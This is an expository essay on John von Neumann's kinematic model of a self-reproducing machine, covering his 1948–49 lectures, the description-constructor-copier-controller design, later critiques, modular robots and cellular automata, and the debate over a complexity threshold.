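# Von Neumann's kinematic model of self-reproduction and the 1948 Hixon Symposium lecture

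## The 1948 lecture and the machine in a reservoir of parts

The kinematic model of self-reproduction is an imagined machine that floats in a container of loose parts, picks out those it needs and assembles them into a second machine like itself. John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-American mathematician who also worked out the logical design of early computers, described it in 1948 to show that a machine can, in principle, build its equal. He never built it or finished its design. His plan for organising such a machine has lasted. In this plan, one unit follows a coded description as instructions and another copies the same description for the offspring. Later writers have disputed whether reproduction needs such a plan, whether machines below some level of complexity can only make simpler machines, and how far the plan anticipated the role of DNA.

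Von Neumann called the machine an automaton, meaning anything whose internal states and inputs determine what it does next, and he counted organisms as natural automata. In June 1948 he gave three talks on the subject to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, probably to prepare for a larger occasion. On 20 September he read a paper at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on the brain and behaviour in Pasadena. The paper was published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He covered the same material at more length in the last of five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949.

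Von Neumann died before he could edit the Illinois lectures. Arthur Burks, a logician who had worked with him on computers, published them in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), together with an unfinished manuscript from 1952–53. The tape recording was bad and no longer exists, and the typescript had gaps. Burks filled them using two sets of listeners' notes and his own words, so the published wording is not always von Neumann's. For the June talks, Burks had only attendees' notes and memories. Those talks contained the most detailed account of the machine's parts that Burks knew of, so the mechanical details rest largely on his reconstruction.

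### The puzzle of complication

Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long stretches of evolution they have had more complicated descendants. Von Neumann pointed out that this contradicts what we would expect from machines. A machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it makes, and the same seems to hold for any automaton A that can build an automaton B. A must in some way contain a complete description of B, as well as whatever reads the description and carries it out. A should therefore be more complicated than B, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last, a tendency von Neumann called degenerative.

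At Illinois, von Neumann described these as two states of mind, either of which a person can enter within a minute. In each, a certain statement feels obvious, but the two statements contradict each other. He considered one possible resolution: a gene acts only inside another organism, so perhaps it needs to provide only a few cues rather than a description of the whole offspring. That might explain reproduction, but he thought it could not explain evolution, which began with simple things in lifeless surroundings and produced complicated ones.

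Von Neumann called the quantity at issue "complication", for want of a better name. He meant the complexity of what an object can do, regardless of how complex the object itself is. He gave no exact definition and thought it was too early for one. Physicists had studied simple mechanical and thermodynamic systems for a long time before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy, and he expected to need worked examples too. Nobody understood organisms well enough to use them as examples, so he turned to hypothetical machines whose every property he could specify himself.

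### What von Neumann took from Turing

Von Neumann borrowed the method from the English logician Alan Turing, who some twelve years earlier had given a general definition of a computing machine. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and works on a long paper tape of squares, each either blank or marked with a dot. At every step it inspects one square. Its present state and the content of that square determine which state it enters next, whether the tape moves one square forward, one back or not at all, and what the machine writes in the square it then sees. A full table of these rules defines the machine. Turing saw that any such table can be written in a finite code, and that a single fixed machine can read the code and imitate the machine it describes. This universal machine can produce any sequence of digits that any Turing machine can produce. It can match even machines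 twice its size because the tape supplies whatever it lacks. Von Neumann thought this ability no more mysterious than reading a dictionary and a grammar and following their instructions.

Von Neumann found Turing's procedure too narrow in one respect for his own question, because a Turing machine outputs marks on a tape, and a tape is quite different from the machine that marks it. The same is true of computers, and of the networks of idealised nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had analysed, whose output is pulses. Von Neumann wanted an automaton whose output is other automata. Turing's universal imitator then becomes a universal builder, which can make any machine from a description of it, including a copy of itself.

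### How the machine catches and joins parts

A machine can produce things of its own kind only if both are made of the same materials, so von Neumann began with a list of elementary parts. Each part is a black box, defined only by how it responds to each stimulus. A practically unlimited supply of these parts floats in a large container, the reservoir, along with the automaton, which is made entirely of such parts. The automaton picks up parts and puts them together, or takes apart assemblies that it meets.

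Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, pictured the reservoir as a lake with parts drifting at random over its surface. He thought the randomness served only to bring every kind of part within reach, and that the parts could just as well be laid out in order for the machine to go to them. Burks also named the model "kinematic" because it deals with movement, contact, positioning, fusing and cutting, and ignores force and energy.

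In the June 1948 talks, von Neumann described eight kinds of parts. In his model, time runs in discrete steps, and each part takes one step to respond.

| Part | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Stimulus organ | Sends a signal on if it receives one from any of its inputs ("p or q") |
| Coincidence organ | Sends a signal only if both inputs are active ("p and q") |
| Inhibitory organ | Sends a signal if one input is active and the other is not ("p and not q") |
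| Stimuli producer | Acts as a source of signals |
| Rigid member | Serves as a girder for the frame and carries no signals |
| Fusing organ | Welds or solders two parts together when stimulated |
| Cutting organ | Undoes a joint when stimulated |
| Muscle | Is rigid at rest, contracts to zero length when stimulated, and stays contracted while the signal lasts |

The machine's memory holds a description of the thing to be built. The memory is also made of parts from the reservoir. It is a zigzag chain of girders in which an extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0. If the description calls for a muscle, the machine waits until a drifting part touches the two stimulus organs protruding from it, then tests the part with a signal. A muscle contracts, while a stimulus organ passes the signal on and a girder does not. Freitas and Merkle (2004) write in their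 survey, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that the machine throws back a wrong part and tries another. Burks found only a few remarks by von Neumann on this testing, and the examples leave out harder cases, such as telling a fusing organ from a cutting organ.

Joining two girders takes two muscles and a fusing organ. Let a be a point on one girder, b a point on the other, and c the working end of the fusing organ. Burks thought the procedure went roughly like this:

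1. Muscle 1 lies between a and b, and muscle 2 lies between a and c.
2. Signals reach both muscles, which contract to nothing, so that one time step later a, b and c are together.
3. A signal reaches the fusing organ, which welds a to b.
4. The signals to the muscles stop. The muscles return to their original length, and muscle 1 comes away from the new joint at one end or both.

Burks noticed that von Neumann does not seem to have discussed how the muscles become attached to the girders or how they detach. In June 1948, von Neumann suspected that the model needs either three dimensions or a Riemann surface, a kind of plane with several connected sheets. Burks thought two dimensions were probably enough, since von Neumann's later model uses only two.

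### Parts too large and parts too small

Von Neumann never settled on a final list of parts. In the June talks he described eight kinds, and at the Hixon Symposium he said that about a dozen would do. At Illinois he mentioned 10, 12 or 15 at one point and one or two dozen at another. The number matters little, because one can lengthen the list by adding parts whose functions combinations of other parts could already perform, or shorten it to a single part by giving that part every function.

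How much each part can do matters much more. Burks's own list of 1969 has nine kinds of part, including a sensing element that by definition recognises every kind, so the problem of recognition does not arise. In the 1948 talks, the machine had to identify an unknown object by prodding it and observing the result.

Von Neumann had warned against this at Illinois, where he spent longer on how to choose the parts than on the parts themselves. He said that if the elementary objects resemble whole living organisms, one has "killed the problem", because one has attributed to the parts the very functions one hoped to understand. Someone who admits nothing larger than a molecule or an atom will instead get stuck on problems in chemistry and quantum mechanics, which are important but come before any question about organisation. He had no rule for choosing parts between these extremes except common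 sense. He compared the difficulty to choosing axioms for geometry, where one should neither assume the theorems one wants to prove nor start from a much earlier branch of mathematics.

Von Neumann acknowledged that defining the parts instead of explaining them leaves out half of the problem, and that this might be "the more important half". The omitted half includes why the working parts of organisms are the particular molecules and aggregates they are, and why their sizes run from a few microns to a few decimetres, far above the scale of elementary particles.

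Von Neumann also set energy aside in June 1948, thinking he might later add a battery as another part. By December 1949 he was listing "entities which supply energy" among the units, but he didn't explain how a machine would use them. The machine also makes none of its own parts. Its surroundings supply them ready-made, and Freitas and Merkle observe that they are of a fairly high order, though they compare this to living cells in a bath of oxygen, glucose and nutrients. The comparison is only partly fair, because a cell makes its own working parts from what it takes in. The machine doesn't repair itself either, and *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, notes that the basic machine would be very susceptible to damage from its surroundings.

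Von Neumann left the kinematic model because he wanted to concentrate on the logic of construction and avoid, at first, the geometry and kinematics of moving parts. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid of cells instead, and in 1952 von Neumann began the cellular model. In this model, machines are patterns of states on a grid of squares, and they build by changing the states of squares.

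### Later machines

Engineers and programmers have since returned to models with moving parts. Von Neumann's warning is useful for judging their results, as a reminder to check what a single part can do before a machine picks it up.

The best-known robot of this kind does badly on the test. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes a robot made of a stack of cubes, each about four inches on a side, which swivel along a diagonal and grip their neighbours with electromagnets. According to Cornell University's account of the work, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), a stack of four bends over and sets one of its own cubes on the table. The other three then fetch more cubes from "feeding stations" and add them to the new stack, which helps by standing itself up. Power comes through contacts in the table. Each part is a motorised cube that already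 contains the complete computer program for replication, put there by the people who made it. The parent therefore has no instructions to pass on and reproduces only the arrangement of four identical blocks. Hod Lipson, who ran the laboratory, would probably not be much troubled by this, because he regards self-replication as a matter of degree that depends heavily on the environment.

Lee and Chirikjian (2007), in *Robotic self-replication*, tried to use smaller parts. Their robot assembles a working replica from six simpler subsystems lying in a partly structured setting. They also counted the active elements in each subsystem and the connections between subsystems, which at least quantifies how much the parts contribute.

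Recent modular robots are still built from complicated parts. *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Truss Link", a bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres and is mechanically close to von Neumann's muscle. But each link also contains a microcontroller, a battery and magnetic connectors, and can crawl by itself. Six links joined in stages and folded into a tetrahedron, which then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick. One robot also helped a flat arrangement of links fold into a tetrahedron. A human operator controlled all of the physical experiments, and Wyder and colleagues claim that their robots grow, not that they reproduce.

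*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), another project with Lipson, did produce a full copy. Each module has two motorised joints, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets at both ends. A five-module robot docked with five loose modules one after another, the new modules folded into the same shape, and a programmed movement broke the two bodies apart. A three-module robot did the same with three loose modules. The spare modules lay scattered about, which is closer to von Neumann's reservoir than a feeding station is. However, a person watched the scene, steered the parent to each module with commands to step forward or turn, and judged by eye whether the magnets had caught. Together, the robot and the person did most of what von Neumann's machine was supposed to do by itself. Zhang and colleagues report one success for each body shape and have not yet tested whether an offspring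 can make a copy in turn.

The attempt that best heeds the warning exists only in simulation. Stevens (2011), in *A self-replicating programmable constructor in a kinematic simulation environment*, placed cubic parts in a three-dimensional space where they can move, connect and disconnect, and where matter is conserved. Stevens's earlier poster, *A kinematic model of a self-replicating programmable constructing machine*, lists six kinds of part. A wire carries a signal, and a nor-gate gives a signal only when it receives none. The other four slide, rotate, connect or disconnect a neighbouring part. Each part does little alone, and the list clearly resembles von Neumann's.

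Stevens also addressed a problem on which von Neumann had made only a few remarks. Stevens's machine receives a disorganised collection of parts and must identify each one. *Parts closure in a kinematic self-replicating programmable constructor* describes a series of six filters, each of which detects one kind of part in a particular orientation. In the filter for nor-gates, the unknown part slides across the input of a wire. Only a nor-gate facing the right way will send a signal into that wire, and the signal diverts the part onto a side track. If a part gets through all six filters undetected, the machine turns it and sends it round again, and identifies it after at most 24 passes. The filter for slide parts has to come first, because a test signal could make an undetected slide part push pieces of the apparatus out of place.

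These parts are idealised, and none of the six supplies energy. Within those limits, the simulation shows that moving, catching and joining parts creates no new obstacle for a machine that copies itself. It also shows that memory makes up most of such a machine, accounting for 49,152 of the constructor's 59,504 parts.

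## How a description, a constructor, a copier and a controller reproduce a machine

Von Neumann's plan combines a coded description of a machine with three units that act on the description. At Illinois, he guessed that exact definitions of the elementary parts would fill no more than two printed pages. These definitions make it possible to describe any machine unambiguously, encode the description in binary digits and record them in the chain of girders that serves as the machine's memory. He wrote φ(X) for the chain that describes a machine X. He thought that, at first, the chain should list the steps for building X in order, rather than the parts of X and how they fit together. The chain could also be looped, and he suspected that our preference for linear codes is mostly "a literary habit".

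The constructor, A, receives φ(X) and builds X from the parts floating nearby. The same A can build every X, just as Turing's universal machine can imitate every computing machine. The copier, B, duplicates any chain it receives without interpreting it. In 1948 von Neumann compared B to a machine that reads a punched tape and punches an identical one.

Neither the constructor, A, nor the copier, B, settles the puzzle of complication. A produces X only from a description that is, on any reasonable view, as complicated as X, and two copies of a chain are no more complicated than one. Von Neumann admitted this to his Illinois audience before he introduced the controller, C, which has no creative ability. C sets A and B to work in the right order, ties the results together and separates them from the machine.

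Let M stand for A, B and C together. When M carries the chain φ(X), A builds X, B copies the chain, and C attaches a copy to X and releases the pair. So for every machine X,

M + φ(X) → X + φ(X),

where the right-hand side shows only what M releases. But M is itself a machine made of the standard parts, so there is a chain φ(M), and we can put M in the place of X:

M + φ(M) → M + φ(M).

The machine has now built a copy of itself. Von Neumann pointed out that none of the three units can reproduce itself alone, although all three are necessary for the machine to reproduce.

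### Why the plan is not circular

Von Neumann argued that the last step is legitimate, even though C's task refers to X and X includes C. He had defined A and B before mentioning this particular X, and had defined C for any X, so he could choose an X that contains all three. In 1948 he had made the same point in terms of time, saying that M exists before anyone forms the chain φ(M) and that adding the chain doesn't change M.

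Another worry is that the complete machine consists of M and the chain φ(M), so a full description would have to describe the chain too, including the part that describes the chain, and so on forever. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter from a 1980 NASA summer study of self-replicating systems, lists this among the common arguments against reproducing machines. Such a description would also be too large. In his 1952–53 manuscript, von Neumann calculated that in the cellular model, a chain describing a rectangle of n squares fills at least 2n + 12 squares, so it could never fit inside the rectangle.

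The plan avoids the regress because φ(M) describes only M. The offspring gets its chain from B, which can copy a chain without a description of it. M therefore uses the same chain twice. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it piece by piece without interpreting it. *Origins of Life* (2017) calls copying and construction two fundamentally different physical processes, though they may have the same outcome. In the manuscript, von Neumann treated copying as the decisive step because B has a fixed size but can copy a chain of any length.

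A sentence can reproduce itself in the same way:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this sentence produces a copy of it. The words in quotation marks correspond to φ(M). The reader writes them once without the marks, as an instruction to follow, and once with the marks, as text for the next reader to copy. The quotation needs to contain only the first half of the sentence. Programmers have used this principle to write many short programs that print their own text.

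Löfgren (1968), in *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction*, quotes the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's claim about self-reproducing automata, first made in 1959, that "the very notion of such automata appears to contain an internal inconsistency". Rosen treated an automaton as a function, a rule that assigns an output to each input. Mathematicians usually treat a function as a set of input-output pairs. If an automaton f turns some input a into f itself, then the pair (a, f) belongs to f, so f is contained in one of its own members. A common axiom of set theory, the axiom of restriction, forbids such loops.

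S. G. Guttman replied in 1966 that the difficulty disappears if the product differs from its maker, however slightly. Löfgren showed that this doesn't help. If the product can do everything its maker does, and more, it can also turn the same input into the product, so it can produce itself and the circularity returns.

Löfgren answered that Rosen had mistaken independence for inconsistency. If ordinary set theory is consistent, one can add either the axiom of restriction or its negation without creating a contradiction. Ordinary reasoning can therefore neither prove that functions of Rosen's kind exist nor rule them out. Löfgren also observed that von Neumann meant something more modest by self-reproduction, because his machine depends on parts and surroundings that the theory takes for granted, and saw no logical difficulty in that. M has to assemble another body that behaves as M does,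 not output the mathematical function that defines its behaviour. This seems a sufficient answer to Rosen for the kinematic model. Löfgren thought the stricter notion mattered mainly for a formal theory of evolution, which would have to explain how the ability to reproduce arose.

### The order of building and copying

In the 1948 version, A first builds the new machine. B then copies the chain and inserts the copy into the new machine. The parent keeps the original chain and can start again.

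At Illinois, von Neumann reversed the order and had both units consume what they read. B takes in the chain and produces two copies. A uses up one while it builds, and C attaches the other to the offspring. This leaves the parent with nothing to read. Burks noticed the problem and added a fix in brackets, having B make three copies. As *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains, A consumes one copy, the offspring receives another, and the parent keeps the third.

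For example, suppose that M has 1,000 parts and that the chain needs 5 parts to describe each of them. Then φ(M) has 5,000 parts and a complete machine has 6,000.

| Stage | Parts with two copies | Parts with three copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start: M with its chain | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| B has replaced the chain with copies | 11,000 | 16,000 |
| A has used up one copy and built a new M | 7,000 | 12,000 |
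| After separation: the parent | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| After separation: the offspring | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The two-copy version reproduces the machine, but the number of complete machines never grows. After ten rounds there is still only one, along with ten bare M's that can do nothing until someone gives them a chain. With three copies, the number of complete machines doubles every round, reaching 1,024 after ten, as long as the loose parts last. The 1948 version achieves the same growth with a single copy, because A doesn't destroy what it reads.

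*Theoretical Background* suggests that von Neumann used duplicate instructions to answer critics who might say that construction could corrupt the instructions. The Illinois lecture gives a simpler reason, which is that the constructor, A, destroys the copy it works from.

### By-products and mutations

The chain can describe more than M. If F is any other machine, a chain for M and F together gives

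M + φ(M + F) → M + F + φ(M + F).

The offspring carries the same chain as its parent, so it also builds an F when it reproduces. Von Neumann regarded this as normal for an organism, which makes other things besides more organisms.

He then asked what happens if one element of the system changes at random. If the change is in A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce completely. C might start the other units at the wrong moment or fail to make a connection. Von Neumann called such a change lethal. Even if the damaged parent still reproduced, its offspring would not inherit the damage, because A builds from the chain without examining the parent's body.

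A change in the part of the chain that describes M leaves the parent working, but the parent then builds a faulty machine and gives it the faulty chain. Von Neumann concluded that this offspring would be sterile. He allowed no exceptions, although some changes to A, B or C would presumably do no harm.

If the change falls in the description of F, the offspring has an intact M, an altered by-product F′ and a chain that describes F′. It can reproduce, and all its descendants will make F′ too. This mutation is heritable because B copies the chain without interpreting it, and so duplicates an altered chain as readily as the original. With the invented numbers above, the chain contains five-sixths of a complete machine's parts, so most random changes would occur there.

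Von Neumann wanted the definition of self-reproduction to include heritable mutation. A growing crystal reproduces itself by any naive definition, and he thought this requirement was one way to exclude it.

### Whether a machine needs a description of itself

The derivation shows that a description is enough for reproduction, but not that a machine needs one. Von Neumann's view on whether it does became firmer between 1949 and 1953.

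At Illinois, von Neumann treated the description as a convenience. He allowed that a machine shop could have a tool that scans any object, lists its parts and connections, and builds another from the list. Given itself to scan, this tool would come close to reproducing itself. But every known way of copying an object passes through a description, so he thought it easier to start with one. Scanning a machine is also more awkward than reading a linear chain, because the machine's parts connect in all directions and it is hard to keep track of which ones the tool has already listed.

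In the manuscript of 1952–53, von Neumann gave what Burks considered a more fundamental reason for copying a description instead of the machine itself. To find out what state a part is in, the copier has to stimulate it and observe the reaction. In the reservoir, for example, the test for a muscle is to make it contract. Other parts of an active machine may also respond to the stimulus, so the machine can change during the inspection in ways that are hard to predict. The chain that holds the description does not change when the copier, B, probes it.

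Von Neumann also thought it very likely, but did not prove, that any procedure for copying an automaton directly, without a description, would fail because it would lead to a contradiction like Richard's paradox. This paradox begins with a list of all the expressions that define functions from the natural numbers to 0 or 1. One then defines a new function whose value at each number n is the opposite of the nth function's value at n. The new definition seems to belong on the list, yet its function differs from every function there. Von Neumann planned a footnote referring to Turing but never wrote it. Burks guessed that he had in mind Turing's proof that no machine can decide for every machine whether it will ever stop, which uses a similar argument.

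*Theoretical Background* summarises an intermediate case due to C. Y. Lee and James Thatcher. Their machine starts with an empty memory but contains a circuit that, when stimulated, outputs a description of the rest of the machine. The circuit is simple enough that the machine can work out the circuit's structure from this output. The machine then has a complete description of itself and can follow von Neumann's plan. It still starts with most of that description, held in the circuit instead of in memory.

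Richard Laing went further. In a series of papers in the 1970s he designed machines that are chains of molecule-like units, which slide against one another, change state and detect such changes. One of them reproduces itself by self-inspection. Freitas and Merkle give the procedure, which starts from a chain containing a special-purpose constructor, a general-purpose constructor and a destroyer:

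1. The special-purpose constructor builds four tools: an analyser, an inferrer, a second general-purpose constructor and a second destroyer.
2. The analyser identifies every unit of the original chain. The inferrer uses this information to have the second constructor build an emitter.
3. The emitter puts out a description of the whole original chain.
4. The second destroyer removes the emitter, and the first destroyer removes the four tools.
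5. The original general-purpose constructor builds a new chain from the description, and the first destroyer removes the description.

Laing (1977), in *Automation self-reference*, presented such a machine as a counterexample to a conjecture of von Neumann's. It is a counterexample if the conjecture is that no machine can reproduce without starting from a description. But von Neumann's remark about Richard's paradox can also mean that no procedure will copy every automaton, including those not designed for inspection. Laing's machine is designed for inspection, so it doesn't refute that claim. One way to deal with the problem of disturbance, mentioned in *Theoretical Background*, is to make part of the system passive on a signal so that an active part can examine it. Laing's procedure also makes a description during copying, as von Neumann had said copying always does. In other variants,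 according to Freitas and Merkle, the machine acts on each piece of information as it arrives and never stores all of it.

A machine that reproduces by self-inspection passes on whatever state it is in when the analyser examines it, so its offspring inherit damage and wear along with any improvements. Inspection also gets harder as machines become more complex. Freitas and Merkle quote a critic named Friedman, who thought inspection might be practical in von Neumann's sea of parts but could not see how sensors would reach the inside of a machine with an enormous number of molecular parts.

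In *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection*, Suthakorn and Chirikjian describe a small physical example, in which a robotic system observed the layout of a transistor circuit mounted on Lego. The observations went into the circuit as assembly commands, and the circuit drove the robotic system to build a replica without any stored building instructions. But only the circuit reproduced, and they counted the rest of the robot as a tool. *Theoretical Background* describes Laing's work with some enthusiasm but still recommends that stored instructions should be the central strategy for any physical machine, because the alternatives are mostly more complex.

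### Accuracy in a world without ready-made designs

The strongest case for a separate description comes from physics. In *Constructor Theory of Life*, Marletto (2014) asks what accurate reproduction requires under "no-design laws", which are laws of physics that don't contain the design of living things. Under such laws, the raw materials available in unlimited amounts can perform only a few simple tasks, with limited accuracy, and their interactions can't produce anything that performs a complicated task well. These conditions would fail if bacteria counted as raw material, or if a natural force copied the arrangement of a bacterium's atoms onto loose matter.

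Marletto begins with any object that performs a complicated task accurately, such as a car factory. Nothing in nature can make a car in one go, so the factory must break the work into steps, and those into smaller ones, until it reaches steps that happen by themselves. The robots that perform the steps could also make other things, so something else in the factory must specify which steps to perform and when. She calls this the recipe.

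The factory also wears out, so something has to renew both the robots and the recipe. The factory can build new robots by following the recipe. The recipe itself has to be copied blindly, one unit at a time, because a second recipe for making it would need a third, and by assumption it can't come from the laws of physics. The copying must also correct its own errors, which requires units with discrete values, because if every intermediate value were permitted, nothing would count as an error.

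For an object whose task is to make another of itself, this gives von Neumann's arrangement, in which a copier and a constructor both work on a recipe. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) restates the conclusion that, under no-design laws, this arrangement is both necessary and sufficient for accurate self-reproduction. Marletto rejects scanning as an alternative. A scanner given a bacterium could not rebuild it accurately from simple materials, because without a recipe it would have no standard for telling a mistake from a feature. An organism that copied its whole body would accumulate errors for the same reason.

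Laing's machine and Marletto's argument are compatible. Laing's system is deterministic, and it shows that reproduction doesn't logically require a description at the start. Marletto considers a world where things wear out and go wrong, and her claim covers only reproduction of high and improvable accuracy. She accepts that crude replicators, such as short strands of RNA, could manage without a vehicle to copy them. Damage is inherited in Laing's scheme, as her argument would lead one to expect.

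The two come close at one point. Marletto allows one sort of object to serve as its own recipe, a chain of simple, freely available units such as a strand of DNA. This explains why B can copy φ(M) directly better than von Neumann's remarks about linearity do. But Laing's machines are also chains of units. If those units were simple enough to count as raw material, the whole machine might qualify as its own recipe, and even accurate reproduction would not need a separate recipe. That seems unlikely in practice, because the units would have to do the machine's work as well as carry its plan.

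## Whether there is a threshold of complexity

At Illinois, von Neumann drew a conclusion that goes beyond what his plan proves. He said that below some minimum number of parts, any automaton that makes another makes a less complicated one. Above the minimum, an automaton can make others that are as complicated as itself, or more so. If the process is "properly arranged", it can become "explosive", with each automaton producing more capable ones. In Pasadena a year earlier, he had been more careful about the first claim, saying only that complication is "probably" degenerative at low levels.

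Von Neumann guessed that with one or two dozen kinds of simple parts, the minimum number of parts would be "in the millions". He had no good estimate, but expected someone to work one out before very long. He also knew that the number depends on how one defines the parts, and that the claim would stay vague until someone defined complication. Still, he thought something like it was true even if one measures complication just by counting parts. This is a crude measure, since a heap of girders can have more parts than a working machine, but we can use it to check the claim against examples.

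### An offspring larger than its parent

Suppose again that M, which consists of the constructor, copier and controller, has 1,000 parts, and that a chain needs 5 parts to describe each part of a machine. Suppose also that the by-product F has 200 parts. The chain φ(M + F) then describes 1,200 parts, so it has 6,000 parts itself.

| Machine | Working parts | Parts in the chain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
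| Parent: M + φ(M + F) | 1,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Offspring: M + F + φ(M + F) | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,200 |
| Grandchild: M + F + φ(M + F) | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,200 |

The parent has made a machine larger than itself, so construction need not be degenerative. But the gain happens only once, because the parent lacked the F that its chain described and the offspring has it.

For growth to continue, the chain has to change. Suppose an accident adds 1,000 parts to the grandchild's chain, and they happen to describe another useful device of 200 parts. The grandchild now has 8,200 parts, and its offspring will have 8,400. Each part added to the body requires six parts in all, the part itself and five to describe it, while M stays the same. Von Neumann discussed mutations in which one element changes at random. These alter a chain without making it much longer, so unlimited growth also needs insertions,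 or stretches of chain that get copied twice.

In his 1952–53 manuscript, von Neumann listed evolution as the last of five questions and made only a few remarks on it. He saw no difficulty in designing an automaton that alters its own description in response to its experience, so that its offspring inherit the changes. He also noticed that automata reproducing on the same grid would collide, which might lead to natural selection. He thought both ideas needed much more work, and he didn't return to them.

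The larger offspring is more complicated than its parent in von Neumann's sense, which concerns what an object can do, because it has a working F where the parent had only a plan for one. By one modern measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates an object, the offspring contains nothing new. The parent's chain already described F, and the offspring is simply what the parent produces, so anyone who can describe the parent can describe the offspring with a few more words. This does not rescue the argument that a maker must always exceed its product, to which the plan was an answer. It does show that construction alone is no source of new designs, which have to come from changes in the chain.

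The example also doesn't support von Neumann's claim that machines below a threshold of complexity can only make simpler ones, because it describes only one machine, which can make its equal or better. The figure of 1,000 for M is invented, so it can't locate a threshold either.

### Small things that copy themselves

If all copying counts as reproduction, the part of the claim about machines below the threshold is false. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose, working partly with his son Roger, made wooden blocks of two shapes, A and B, that lie loose in a narrow tray. Shaking the tray from side to side links the blocks only if a hooked pair is already among them. The pair tilts its neighbours so that they hook together in the same way, so an AB pair produces more AB pairs and a BA pair produces more BA pairs.

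Each pair of blocks has only two parts, far fewer than the millions, and makes another pair of equal complexity. The blocks therefore matter for explaining copying but contribute little to explaining growth in complexity. *Who Needs Genomes?* (McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, 2001) distinguishes limited heredity, in which a small number of variants can reproduce, from unlimited heredity, in which indefinitely many can. The simple blocks have two variants, so their heredity is limited. Most of the ingenuity is also in the shapes that Penrose cut, and von Neumann had warned about this kind of help from the parts.

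Burks gave an even simpler case in an essay reprinted in 1970. Each cell in a grid is 0 or 1, and a cell becomes 1 whenever a neighbour is 1. If a single cell counts as an automaton, a cell in state 1 reproduces itself all over the grid. Burks concluded that a definition of self-reproduction must require some minimum complexity, and proposed that the reproducer should also be able to compute whatever a universal Turing machine can.

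This proposal is stronger than it may seem. Universal computation, unlike complication, is exactly defined, and neither a crystal nor a pair of wooden blocks can perform it. A machine built on von Neumann's plan also needs little extra to perform it. When Burks completed von Neumann's manuscript, he observed that computing and constructing are similar activities in the cellular model. A universal computer and a universal constructor both read a long tape and send signals into an arm that changes the states of cells.

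The requirement doesn't exclude the trivial reproduction Burks wanted to exclude. In 1973 the computer scientist Gabor Herman described a cellular system that has a universal computer and constructor but still reproduces trivially, because the rules of the cells account for most of the reproduction. He concluded that we can learn little about biological reproduction from universality and self-reproduction together, and that the definition needed another condition.

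Christopher Langton, who later founded the field of artificial life, thought that Burks's requirement was also too strict, because the first molecules that reproduced were surely not universal constructors and a definition should not exclude them. In 1984 he proposed that a reproducer must both follow a stored description as instructions and copy it without interpreting it, as von Neumann's machine does.

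Langton's own example is a square loop of 86 cells, each in one of eight states. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of the field, places it in the "third generation" of such designs, of which von Neumann's was the first. It works as follows:

1. Signals circulate around the loop, which has an arm sticking out at one corner.
2. At the junction each signal splits in two. One copy goes on around the loop and the other travels down the arm.
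3. At the tip of the arm, the signals act as instructions to extend the arm or to turn left. The same set of instructions builds all four sides of the new loop.
4. The arm closes on itself, and the new loop separates with its own signals inside. The whole cycle takes 151 steps.

The loop is good evidence that copying and decoding a description takes far fewer than a million parts. Other researchers have since made loops with 12 cells or fewer. But Langton's loop contains no general constructor. Its signals can describe very little besides loops, and the rules of the grid supply much of the procedure for building them. Langton's criterion therefore separates loops from crystals without requiring any capacity for growth. Hiroki Sayama's "evoloops" of 1999 can vary in size and evolve by natural selection, but mostly towards the smallest size, because small loops reproduce fastest.

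### How many parts von Neumann's plan needs

The cellular machine allows a more direct check on the guess of millions. The mathematician John Kemeny put its size at about 200,000 cells, most of them tape, in a 1955 article in *Scientific American*. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first working version in 1995. It uses slightly extended rules and has a body of about 6,300 cells and a tape of about 145,000. A later version that keeps von Neumann's original 29 states has a body of about 18,600 cells and a tape of nearly 295,000.

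All of these are well below a million, though a cell in a grid is not the same as a part floating in a reservoir. The closest comparison is Stevens's simulated constructor, which has 59,504 moving parts. A machine made of simpler parts can need far more of them. In 1968 Edgar Codd designed a self-reproducing machine for cells with only eight states instead of 29, and Tim Hutton got a corrected version working in 2010. Its body has more than 45 million active cells and its tape has 208 million.

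The range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions confirms von Neumann's remark that the number depends on the parts. Each figure shows that a machine of that size is large enough to carry out the plan, but none is a minimum. To show that a threshold exists, someone would have to prove that no smaller machine can do the same, and nobody seems to have done so for von Neumann's kinds of parts.

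### Growth instead of reproduction

Barry McMullin, an engineer at Dublin City University, argued in 2000 that the dispute over trivial cases had mistaken von Neumann's problem. In his view, von Neumann wanted to know how machines could give rise to ever more complicated machines, and self-reproduction was only part of the answer. The full answer is a class of machines that share the same constructor, copier and controller but differ in F and in the chain that describes it. The class has members of every degree of complexity, since one can always describe a larger F. Mutations in the chain connect them, so there are paths from simple machines to complicated ones.

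The physicist Freeman Dyson had made a similar point about organisms in his memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979). Evolution can produce a more complex organism by modifying and extending the genetic instructions, without redesigning the basic machinery of the cell.

This is the best case for a threshold, but it redefines the threshold as the step from a machine that can build only its own kind to one that can build whatever its instructions describe. A machine of 1,000 parts might be past this threshold while another of a million parts is not. Universality matters because every descendant, however large, can use the same constructor, whereas Langton's loop would need new rules or new machinery to build anything much different from a loop.

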